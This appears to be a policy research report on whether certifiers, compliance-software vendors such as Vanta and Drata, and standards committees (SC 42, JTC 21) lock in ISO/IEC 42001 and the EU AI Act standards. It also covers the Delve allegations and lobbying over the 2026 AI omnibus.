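The records support the obvious reply to worries about lock-in, which is that certifiers can reuse most of what they have because ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001. Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC 08/2026* (2026) points out that the common structure lets organisations combine the AI standard with a management system they already run. DQS says it draws on its information security experience in its AI audits. Companies with ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 9001 certificates often find preparation easier, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). Certifiers can also audit several management systems in one visit, if the report clearly identifies the AI part.

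This reply seems largely right about changes to the text of ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier that learned the AI standard by adapting its knowledge of information security could presumably adapt again. If a committee added a control requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, the certifier would update its checklist and brief its auditors. It would have little reason to fight the change, apart from any effect on audit time.

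But the same overlap gives certifiers a reason to defend management systems as a way of checking AI. Certifiers are skilled at examining policies, interviewing staff and sampling records, and these skills are most valuable if every new problem gets a management standard. A certifier accredited for security, privacy and AI has no strong attachment to any of the three standards, but it would lose business if buyers decided that documented procedures were poor evidence of safety. Its clients may also favor management systems, since a company with one combined set of procedures and one annual visit saves money by keeping everything in that format.

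Overlapping standards may also encourage companies to add new ones instead of replacing old ones. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the quality management standard that the Commission had requested for the EU AI Act. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but CEPA expects companies to adopt both, with large companies absorbing the extra expense and small vendors struggling to pay it. If that happens, a better framework could arrive without existing certifiers losing any clients, and Larkfield would pay for both audits.

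Certifiers could also take part in a move towards testing. ISO says that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes for certifying AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. A regulator that wanted model tests could therefore add them to the management audit and have a laboratory run them. Certifiers would probably resist this much less than a proposal to abolish the audit, although Larkfield might object to the cost.

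## Product evidence: compliance software that builds in AI frameworks

Larkfield will probably start uploading files to a GRC platform long before a certification auditor visits. The software splits ISO/IEC 42001 into tasks, records who is responsible for each and stores the results for the auditor. The software could make a framework hard to leave, even if no vendor lobbied for it, because Larkfield would have built its files and routines around the framework's clauses. But it could also make leaving easier, since it can often use the same files to track another set of rules.

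### How a clause becomes a task

Control A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for assessing how AI systems affect people and society. ISMS.online expects the assessment to consider fairness, accountability, transparency and bias. In a typical product, the requirement would go through six stages:

| Stage | What happens to the impact assessment |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Control A.5.2 calls for an assessment process |
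| Control | The vendor restates this as a task with a code, and Larkfield names an owner |
| Evidence request | The owner uploads a completed assessment of the hiring software |
| Automated check | The software confirms that the file exists and flags it when a review is due |
| Dashboard | Larkfield's completion percentage rises |
| Export | The auditor receives the file, linked to A.5.2 |

Drata, an American compliance software company, writes controls in its own words and uses one library of them for many frameworks. According to its customer guide, *Ready for ISO 42001?*, 38 of these controls map to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard's annex also has 38 controls, but the lists differ because Drata's includes general items such as reviewing changes to software. Drata also supplies templates for four AI policies and suggests a testing schedule for each control, such as a quarterly fairness review.

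An impact assessment is harder to supply ready-made. Drata (2025) tells companies that already follow ISO/IEC 27001 to expect the assessment to be a significant addition. Vanta, a larger rival, wrote different questions for each AI feature of its product when it prepared for its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Larkfield would likewise have to find out how its software affects job applicants, because no template can include that information.

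Automated checks work best on facts that a computer can read. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says that compliance software can connect to a client's systems and pull in data that the client would otherwise submit as dozens of screenshots. For many other controls, including Drata's control on software changes, the customer uploads evidence by hand. Drata's *Example Evidence for Not Monitored Controls (ISO 42001)* asks for proof that colleagues review and approve each change, yet its examples are policy documents. A policy records what Larkfield's engineers are supposed to do, so it would not prove that they did it. Drata does warn that auditors may ask for more.

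The impact assessment has the same weakness. If Larkfield's assessment wrongly concluded that the software treats women fairly, the dashboard would look just as good. The auditor, who doesn't have to test the software, could miss the mistake too.

### The vendor's reading of the rule

Vanta's *The fastest path to EU AI Act compliance* says that the Act "spans over 150 controls, 16 policies" and dozens of other documents. The Act consists of articles and annexes, so these numbers depend on how Vanta divided them up. A customer who works through the list is following Vanta's interpretation of the law and may never read the law itself.

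This gives vendors some influence over how quickly a redesign takes effect. If the Commission changed its guidance on human oversight, Vanta could update its list and give all its customers new tasks at once. If it didn't, they might follow the old guidance for years without knowing it.

Drata announced its ISO/IEC 42001 product in *Full Support for the ISO 42001 compliance framework* (2025), about 13 months after the standard came out. Adding support for a new edition should take less time, since most of the controls would already exist.

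### What vendors stand to lose

Vanta and Drata are private companies, so their revenue figures are mostly outside estimates. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, by Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, puts Vanta's revenue at about $300 million a year, up from roughly $220 million when it raised money in 2025. Sacra estimates Drata's annual revenue at $98 million in January 2025, and that of a smaller competitor, Oneleet, at $9 million in September 2025. Much of this revenue presumably comes from SOC 2, an American type of report in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over customer data.

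AI frameworks probably bring in little revenue by comparison. Even if 500 certified organisations each paid Vanta an extra $10,000 a year for AI features (an invented price), that would be less than 2% of its revenue. Companies still preparing for certification would add to this, and Sacra expects AI governance to become Vanta's next big market, but for now Vanta could lose its ISO/IEC 42001 business without much harm.

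Most vendors also don't depend on a single framework. Drata advertises more than 18 frameworks, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. OneTrust, IBM and ServiceNow sell AI governance software as part of much larger product ranges, so they depend even less on any one framework. Credo AI specialises in AI governance, so it depends more on demand for such software, but a specialist can also support several frameworks.

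These companies might still lobby against a redesign. Their product pages are poor evidence either way, because a vendor that lobbied in Brussels would have no reason to mention it on a page written for customers.

### Leaving the supplier and leaving the framework

Vendors have made it fairly easy for Larkfield to take its compliance records elsewhere. Vanta lets customers bring in controls from earlier audits and opt out of its default ones. TruthVouch, a small vendor, offers exports as PDF files or in OSCAL, a format that other compliance software can read, according to its documentation, *ISO 42001 AI Management System*. Openlane, an open-source rival to Vanta and Drata, promises customers "full control" of their compliance data. That promise suggests some buyers worry about getting stuck with a vendor, but Openlane does give them an alternative.

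Leaving ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder, mostly for reasons unrelated to software. Many companies want SOC 2 reports because their contracts with business partners require them, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If the bank's contract requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way, Larkfield can change vendors freely but cannot drop the standard, even for a better framework, until the bank's purchasing department agrees to accept a replacement.

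Consultants add to the cost. The consultancy Workstreet offers to set up Vanta for a client, write its AI policies, carry out its impact assessments and represent it in interviews with the certification body. A client that buys all of this may learn little about its own system, and might have to hire Workstreet again after a redesign.

It is unclear how often customers face such costs. A vendor's documents describe what Larkfield could do with the software, but not whether Larkfield uses it every day or only in the week before an audit. In the second case, Larkfield would have few habits to change.

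### What a crosswalk carries over

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. Crosswalks are the main reason to expect software to make redesign cheaper. If two frameworks both require staff training, for example, Larkfield can upload its training records once and use them for both.

Compliance software vendors aren't the only source of framework mappings. NIST, the US standards institute, offers a crosswalk between the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and its own voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also has an open mapping of ISO/IEC 42001.

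The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, uses a more exact method. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001* (2024) explains that an analyst can compare two requirements by their wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. The analyst then picks one of five relationships: the new requirement is the same as an existing control, forms part of it, contains it, partly overlaps with it or is unrelated to it. Larkfield's existing work is sure to be enough only in the first two cases.

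A loose crosswalk between two frameworks can make them seem more alike than they are. NIST matches its guidance on retiring AI systems safely to an ISO/IEC 42001 control on operating and monitoring them. Judging by the headings, a company could meet the ISO control by monitoring its hiring software carefully and still lack the plan for switching it off that the NIST guidance covers.

Vanta's advertising suggests that most compliance evidence can be reused across frameworks. In a sample dashboard in *Demonstrate strong AI governance with ISO 42001*, 90% of the evidence overlaps with other frameworks, and in the one for the EU AI Act, 85% does. These are marketing images, so the figures could be wrong for real customers. Vanta's own certification is better evidence, because the company had to pass an audit. Vanta put ISO/IEC 42001 and three older ISO standards into a single set of policies,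 then added new AI assessments.

A high percentage can also mislead because it counts every piece of evidence equally. Suppose a redesigned framework requires 100 pieces of evidence and Larkfield already has 85, such as training records and supplier reviews. The missing 15 might include tests of whether the software treats applicants fairly. Those tests could be the reason for the redesign and take more work than everything else combined.

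Crosswalks therefore help much less if the new framework requires direct tests of AI models. They may also influence what committees write, because a committee that wants companies to adopt its framework quickly has a reason to write it as a list of controls that existing software can add, even if another form would work better.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a former customer accused Delve, a compliance software start-up that investors had valued at $300 million, of faking much of the work it sold. The customer, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (*Delve*, 2026), said the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also said customers could accept the same ten default risks as everyone else and publish a web page listing security measures before they had done any work. According to DeepDelver, Delve drafted auditors' conclusions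 before any independent review, and over 99% of its recent clients went through two audit firms. Sacra puts the number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493, which is also an allegation.

Delve's founders denied all this and called it a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, as Inc. notes. In a statement that Infinity Compliance quotes, Delve also said that it had "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors were responsible for the conclusions. DeepDelver's account may contain errors. For example, it names the AI company Lovable as a client, but Lovable has said it is not one, according to Infinity Compliance.

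Delve later dropped some audit firms and offered customers free re-audits. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of press coverage by UDLAP, a Mexican university. These responses make complaints about poor quality more believable, but they don't establish fraud.

The allegations concern security and privacy frameworks, and there is no sign that they involve ISO/IEC 42001. But AI compliance software uses the same policy templates, uploads and dashboards. An invented impact assessment would be harder to spot than a false claim that every laptop is encrypted, because software can check encryption.

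There is better evidence that Delve's alleged practices were part of a wider problem. In February 2026, a month before the allegations, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained in the Journal of Accountancy about reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". O'Brien had an interest in making this complaint, because Schellman competes with the cheaper auditors he was criticising. But in May the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, acknowledged that some firms were relying too heavily on compliance software. It tells the accountants who inspect other firms' work that, if they see signs of trouble, they may pull about five SOC 2 files from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy). Professional standards require auditors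 to design each audit around the client's own risks.

Contracts between vendors and auditors can make the problem worse. Some vendors sell the software and the audit as a package and set the auditor's fee, or set a deadline regardless of what the auditor finds. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that such terms, and clauses that stop the auditor from criticising the vendor, can threaten the auditor's independence. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has to please both the vendor and the client, and neither wants the audit to find many failures.

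The accountants are also protecting their own role. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, warned that software vendors could move into financial audits next. He wants a more modern SOC 2 that the market can still trust. The AICPA has responded by inspecting auditors more closely, but it has not changed the basic arrangement.

Delve's customers seem to have reacted in much the same way. Inc. reports that several announced they were moving to rival platforms, and Sacra expects established vendors such as Vanta to benefit as those customers redo their certifications. The customers replaced their supplier but kept SOC 2, so a scandal can bring more business to a framework's remaining suppliers, at least in the first few months. This could be a sign of lock-in, but customers might also have kept SOC 2 because it works well when auditors do it properly.

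Buyers may become more careful. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, points out that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable. The bank would then have a reason to ask Larkfield for test results as well as a certificate, which is one way to discourage proxy compliance.

### Software for frontier developers

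Vanta's and Drata's AI products are for ordinary companies that need to reassure customers or comply with the law. Frontier safety frameworks would be a poor fit for this business. A vendor makes money by encoding a rule once and selling the software to many customers, but only about a dozen developers have a frontier safety framework, and each wrote its own. Software built around OpenAI's thresholds would have one customer and need updating whenever OpenAI changed them.

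It is unclear whether any vendor sells such a product. Developers employ plenty of programmers and could build their own tools without announcing it.

The Illinois audits may create a market for software that handles part of the compliance work. Software like Drata's, for example, could record who approved the results of a biological weapons test and when. Like the auditors, a vendor selling it would have a stake in keeping the audits, but almost no stake in where developers set their thresholds.

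## Committee evidence: who writes AI standards and what standards bodies stand to lose

Compliance software and certification audits both start from a text that a committee wrote. JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Standards for the EU AI Act come mainly from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Anyone who wants a better standard has to get it through one of these committees. Members with a stake in the existing standard could block it, and the procedure is slow enough to delay even a redesign that nobody opposes.

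### From proposal to standard

National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and AFNOR in France, vote on international standards; companies and individual experts do not. Suppose one of these bodies proposes a standard for testing hiring software like that of Larkfield, the imaginary company. Other national bodies must vote for the project and supply experts. A working group writes a draft, SC 42 circulates it for comment, and the national bodies vote on a near-final version. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from SC 42's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. One such ballot, on human oversight, opened in November 2025 and ran for 12 weeks, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

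ISO's members review each standard at least every five years to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due for review by the end of 2028, although a national body can propose a revision sooner. SC 42's basic AI vocabulary dates from 2022, and an amendment to cover generative AI was approved only in late 2025, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. No company obviously gained from the old vocabulary, so ISO's procedure probably explains most of the delay.

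In JTC 21, a standard for the AI Act starts with a request from the European Commission. Experts join through their national standards bodies, each of which runs a "mirror committee" to agree on a national position. Once a working group has a draft, anyone in a member country can comment on it during a public Enquiry. The national bodies normally hold a Formal Vote before publication. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. A citation creates the presumption of conformity.

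In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it checks, for example, that tests are reproducible and that requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A harmonised standard can therefore lose its legal force without the committee's consent, though somebody would still have to write a replacement.

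### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The best-known attempt to count them is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added some whom other people's posts or conference biographies described as members. It found 143:

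| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. There is also reason to expect a bias in who declares their membership online, because a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from advertising a committee seat than a civil servant does, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one.

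JTC 21's own survey, launched in March 2025, suggests the opposite. According to the European Commission, it shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This result has problems too, because the Commission gives no response rate and admits that it holds no official figures, and an "independent" could be a freelance consultant.

Neither count shows how many members earn money from checking compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory put DEKRA, which tests and certifies products, in the same category as Philips. The consultancies come closer to that group, and Deloitte and EY each have several people on the committee, but consultants don't have to say who pays them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources think technology companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. If so,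 those consultants would be defending their clients' preferences, which may differ from the consultancies' own interests.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because national bodies cast the votes and few people do the drafting. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed, but someone with the time to attend every meeting can influence that position. One expert recalled that people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Much of this testimony is anonymous and comes from critics, although a former employee of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, described similar behaviour on the record.

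SC 42 seems to be at least as dependent on large companies. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its report, a Huawei vice-president chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. These companies make AI systems or the hardware for them. The evidence from both committees therefore fits George Stigler's original argument, that regulated firms influence their own rules, better than the idea that auditors influence those rules.

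### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

The European Commission replied that those rules would not work for standards because members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of their knowledge. The Commission also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The concern about losing expertise is reasonable, but the Commission could require people to disclose their conflicts instead of excluding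 them.

In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that important issues remained despite the European Commission's detailed answers (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the EU's highest court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though she cannot force it to comply.

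The secrecy makes the lock-in claim hard to check. If a certifier persuaded a working group to drop a better test because the certifier's auditors couldn't run it, outsiders would probably never find out.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission made its original request in May 2023 and gave the standards bodies until April 2025. A new request then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). By October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

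People close to the work explain the delay differently. The secretariat cites the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission mainly blames a shortage of technical expertise. Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas where no established practice existed. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspect large technology companies of stalling so that the work stays at ISO. All of these explanations could be true, but those other than stalling probably account for most of the delay, since they would have applied even if every company had cooperated.

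In December 2025 the main drafts were at very different stages, as ETUC reported:

| Subject of the draft | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Public Enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected in January |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected in February |
| Conformity assessment | Draft expected that month |
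| Risk management | Experts working through over 400 requests to reconsider points |
| Cybersecurity | Experts rewriting the draft after a Commission review |
| Datasets, and bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC departed from their normal procedure and asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each text for information and final comments. If the Enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the Formal Vote, and comments from the Enquiry would wait for the next version. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN-CENELEC defends this as an exceptional and temporary measure that keeps the process open.

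Some of the committee's experts protested. Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, and a tension between speed and consensus. These disputes were about who gets to write the standards, and they are not evidence that anyone defended an old requirement against a better one.

The shortcut could still cause some lock-in. If someone pointed out during the Enquiry that a bias test was too weak, the correction might have to wait for the second edition. Meanwhile, Larkfield would buy software and advice for the first edition, and might not welcome the change. But CEN and CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication, which suggests they did not want to preserve the first one.

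The quality management standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was 41 months after the original request for standards. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from early December, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. It covers one of the ten areas in the request. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators had postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late, and had set fixed dates that apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Larkfield's duties start on 2 December 2027.

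EN 18286 covers how a provider organises itself, something certification auditors already know how to check. Standards on accuracy, robustness and bias would be more useful for judging whether Larkfield's software treats applicants fairly, but these took longer. This order suits certifiers, but they may not have caused it. Committees have written management standards for decades, while nobody has settled how to measure bias across every kind of AI system.

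Outside checkers can even lose work when a standard arrives. Leon Smith gives the example of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until harmonised standards became available in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. The standards then let them assess themselves. A notified body that cared only about income might therefore prefer a late standard to a bad one. Smith also mentions a cement standard that has been under revision for over a decade, so the European system can struggle to update a standard even for something far more familiar than AI.

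### An attempt to keep ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest case of anyone defending an existing AI standard comes from JTC 21's early work on quality management. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use that standard instead of writing a new one. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor on quality management.

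The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose partly because the standard and the AI Act define risk differently. In the Act, risk means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while in the ISO standard it means risk to the organisation. Under the ISO definition, Larkfield might weigh the danger of unfairly rejecting women against the money it would make by releasing its software early.

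The experts eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keep what fitted and change the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

This is good evidence that an early standard can attract defenders who can slow its replacement. But the defenders were mainly companies that would have to comply. A multinational with procedures built around ISO/IEC 42001 saves money if Europe accepts them, and so would a certifier with trained auditors, but there is no sign that certifiers led the campaign. The defenders also lost, because the Commission could compare the standard with a clear legal text and refuse it, and no one has that role for voluntary standards.

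In November 2025 CEN and CENELEC began an Enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard. It would exist alongside EN 18286 but would not have the same role under the EU AI Act.

### What the standards bodies sell

ISO and the national standards bodies sell the texts their committees write, so a new edition gives buyers a reason to pay again. These bodies therefore have little financial reason to resist a redesign that is published as another standard, but they would lose sales if the same rules were available elsewhere for free.

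Standards bodies probably earn little from AI standards alone. If 10,000 organisations (an invented number) each bought a standard at 159 Swiss francs, the price of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO and its members would share about 1.6 million francs. The dispute over free access matters more because it affects the European standards bodies' whole catalogue.

That dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice after two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. In March 2024 the court ruled in their favour, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. ISO and IEC later went to the EU's General Court to challenge the Commission's release of harmonised standards based on their texts.

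The European Commission reads the 2024 ruling as applying to a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. On this reading, the public can ask for EN 18286 but not for the drafts of the other standards. ISO/IEC 42001 also stays behind its paywall, since the Official Journal has not cited it under the AI Act. The ruling thus gives ISO a commercial reason to keep its texts out of European law, even though ISO wants its standards used everywhere.

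ISO and IEC's lawsuit shows that standards bodies will go to court to protect their income. But the case is about who may read a standard for free, and neither outcome would change what the standard requires.

Article 41 of the AI Act is a bigger threat to their role because it lets the Commission write "common specifications" if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. A company that followed them would also get a presumption of conformity. Karen Yeung, a law professor, urged the Commission to use this power once it was clear the standards would be late, and to draft the specifications through a more open process (the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes going further by barring the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental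 rights in EU legislation.

The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. The threat of common specifications may help explain why CEN and CENELEC relaxed their own rules in October 2025, although the Act's approaching deadline would have been reason enough.

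The Commission would find it hard to replace the standards bodies. It reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 with about a dozen officials, who found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and fit with one another, but reviewing a draft is much less work than writing one. Pierson's point about governments that depend on outside experts applies here. The Commission's dependence gives standards bodies some power to keep their role, even if they never lobby for it.

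### BSI's two businesses

BSI, AFNOR and Ireland's NSAI all help to write standards and sell certificates of compliance with them. BSI's AI committee contributes to SC 42, and also to JTC 21 because BSI still takes part in European standardisation despite Brexit.

Several things separate BSI's standards work from its certification work. BSI's staff organise the British committee, but outside experts decide its position. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, over half of the committee's 89 members come from industry, about one in five are academics and two come from civil society. BSI has one vote among many at SC 42. As a certifier, it must follow the accreditation rules on impartiality, including the ban on advising clients.

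These safeguards mostly protect individual decisions. They make it hard for BSI to change a clause to suit its auditors, or to pass a client that has bought its advice. They do less to constrain choices that suit both the standards and certification sides, such as whether to write a management standard for a new problem. BSI has no shareholders, so profits from certification stay in the organisation that also runs the standards committees, and staff on both sides can see that a standard is worth more to BSI if people can be certified against it.

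BSI's standards and certification businesses would sometimes have different interests. If the Commission published free specifications, BSI would lose sales of the text but could still offer to check companies against it, and might gain customers. If a committee replaced annual audits with a public database of test results, the standards business would have a new document to sell, but the certification business would lose its fees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which criticises much of the standards process, does not accuse BSI of bending standards to help its certifiers. The conflict of interest is real, but there is no evidence that it has changed an AI standard.

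### Many interests in one committee

The usual reply to worries about capture is that committee members have too many rival interests to defend anything together. James White and Stefan Larsson (2025), researchers at Lund University, say that standards emerge through conflict and compromise and need not serve "a single, unified cause". They still want more civil society groups and academics to take part.

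JTC 21 fits their description. Its November 2025 plenary drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and consumer representatives have experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for these groups' participation. Its grants for all their standards work, not only AI, average €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the unions. None of these groups has a vote, but they can argue over drafts. The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that large companies don't always win.

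The reply is convincing against the idea of a united constituency but weaker against lock-in, because a text can survive when its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. Once companies, unions and consumer groups have spent three years on a compromise about bias, few of them will want to reopen it, even if they disliked the result. Anyone with a better test would have to persuade most of the same people again. But the slow process also stops bad changes. JTC 21 might have accepted ISO/IEC 42001 in a month if nobody had been able to object.

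A few projects could create a more definite group of defenders. At the end of 2025, JTC 21 was working on competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, which could turn a loose job title into a qualification. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment were drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for schemes that certify AI systems. It could give certifiers a way to move from checking procedures to checking systems, and so a reason to welcome that change.

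### Standards for frontier models

Little of the standards bodies' work resembles a frontier safety framework. The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, and the EU handles the most capable general-purpose models through its code of practice instead. SC 42's work on generative AI has included definitions and concepts, which a developer could not use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

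The closest published standard may be EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) released in January 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI. Its 13 principles cover these systems from design to retirement and address attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). A frontier developer could use the standard to protect a model from attackers, but not to decide whether the model could itself carry out a serious attack.

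Some of the people who might write a frontier standard are already on the committees. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have members on BSI's AI committee, and SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, attended JTC 21's November plenary as part of a national delegation. If they wrote capability thresholds into an ISO standard, the thresholds could stand for five years before a compulsory review, whereas a developer can currently rewrite its own in weeks.

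## Lobbying evidence: what certifiers asked of the 2026 AI omnibus and what they got

Outsiders rarely see what happens in a standards committee, but they can compare what lobbyists ask for with the law that legislators pass. The AI omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, is a good case for making this comparison for certifiers. Notified bodies had begun preparing for the Act when legislators reopened several of the provisions that would give them work.

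The omnibus is still an imperfect test of lock-in, because much of it delayed or removed duties and only some of its changes were redesigns.

### How the omnibus became law

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, in a package with the data omnibus. The Commission wanted to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the standards were late, and to simplify other parts of the Act. It estimated that the changes could save between €297 million and €433 million. Without a new law, the first high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, so legislators had about eight months to pass one.

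The most important dispute for certifiers concerned Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. If a product falls under a Section A law, such as the medical devices regulation, the Act's requirements apply directly to any high-risk AI in it and become part of the product's conformity assessment. If it falls under a Section B law, such as the civil aviation regulation, most of the Act does not apply, and the EU has to add similar requirements to that law later. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, called a move from Section A to Section B a "sector exit".

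The Commission had not proposed taking any sectors out of the AI Act. But two committees of the European Parliament voted to move out product areas such as medical devices, machinery and toys, according to TÜV-Verband's press release *Nach Abstimmung im EU-Parlament*, and the full Parliament later agreed. Talks with the member states and the Commission then broke down. TÜV-Verband said negotiators were still discussing whether to take out machinery and medical devices. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, summarised it as weaker and later duties for industry, plus a ban on AI tools for making sexualised deepfakes.

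The deal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

### The requests and the results

BSI set out its requests in a position paper on the Commission's proposal (BSI, 2026). BSI's Dutch subsidiary is a notified body, so it would carry out some of the checks at issue.

In Germany, TÜV-Verband sent an 11-page statement to members of parliament and several ministries on 20 February 2026. The title of its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), ends with "im Sinne der Prüfstellen", or "in the interest of testing bodies". Such wording is to be expected in a register that exists to record interests. According to the entry, the association wants legal certainty, workable procedures for approving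 notified bodies, and a quick build-up of national structures for testing and supervision. It also wants simplification not to reduce protection for consumers, safety or fundamental rights.

One of the TÜV companies later registered the same campaign. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) repeats the association's description word for word, including a sentence about what "the TÜV-Verband" wants. TÜV Rheinland filed it on 18 June, two days after the European Parliament approved the final text, so it is better evidence that these firms can coordinate than that they influenced the text. Mancur Olson would have expected such coordination from a small group with large stakes.

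| Issue | Commission's proposal | BSI's request | TÜV-Verband's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies' tests of datasets | Dropped the references to them | Restore the references | General call for rules on data quality | Restored |
| Start of high-risk duties | After the Commission decides that support is ready, with latest possible dates | Fixed dates and a strictly limited delay | Welcomed longer deadlines | Fixed dates, the latest the proposal allowed |
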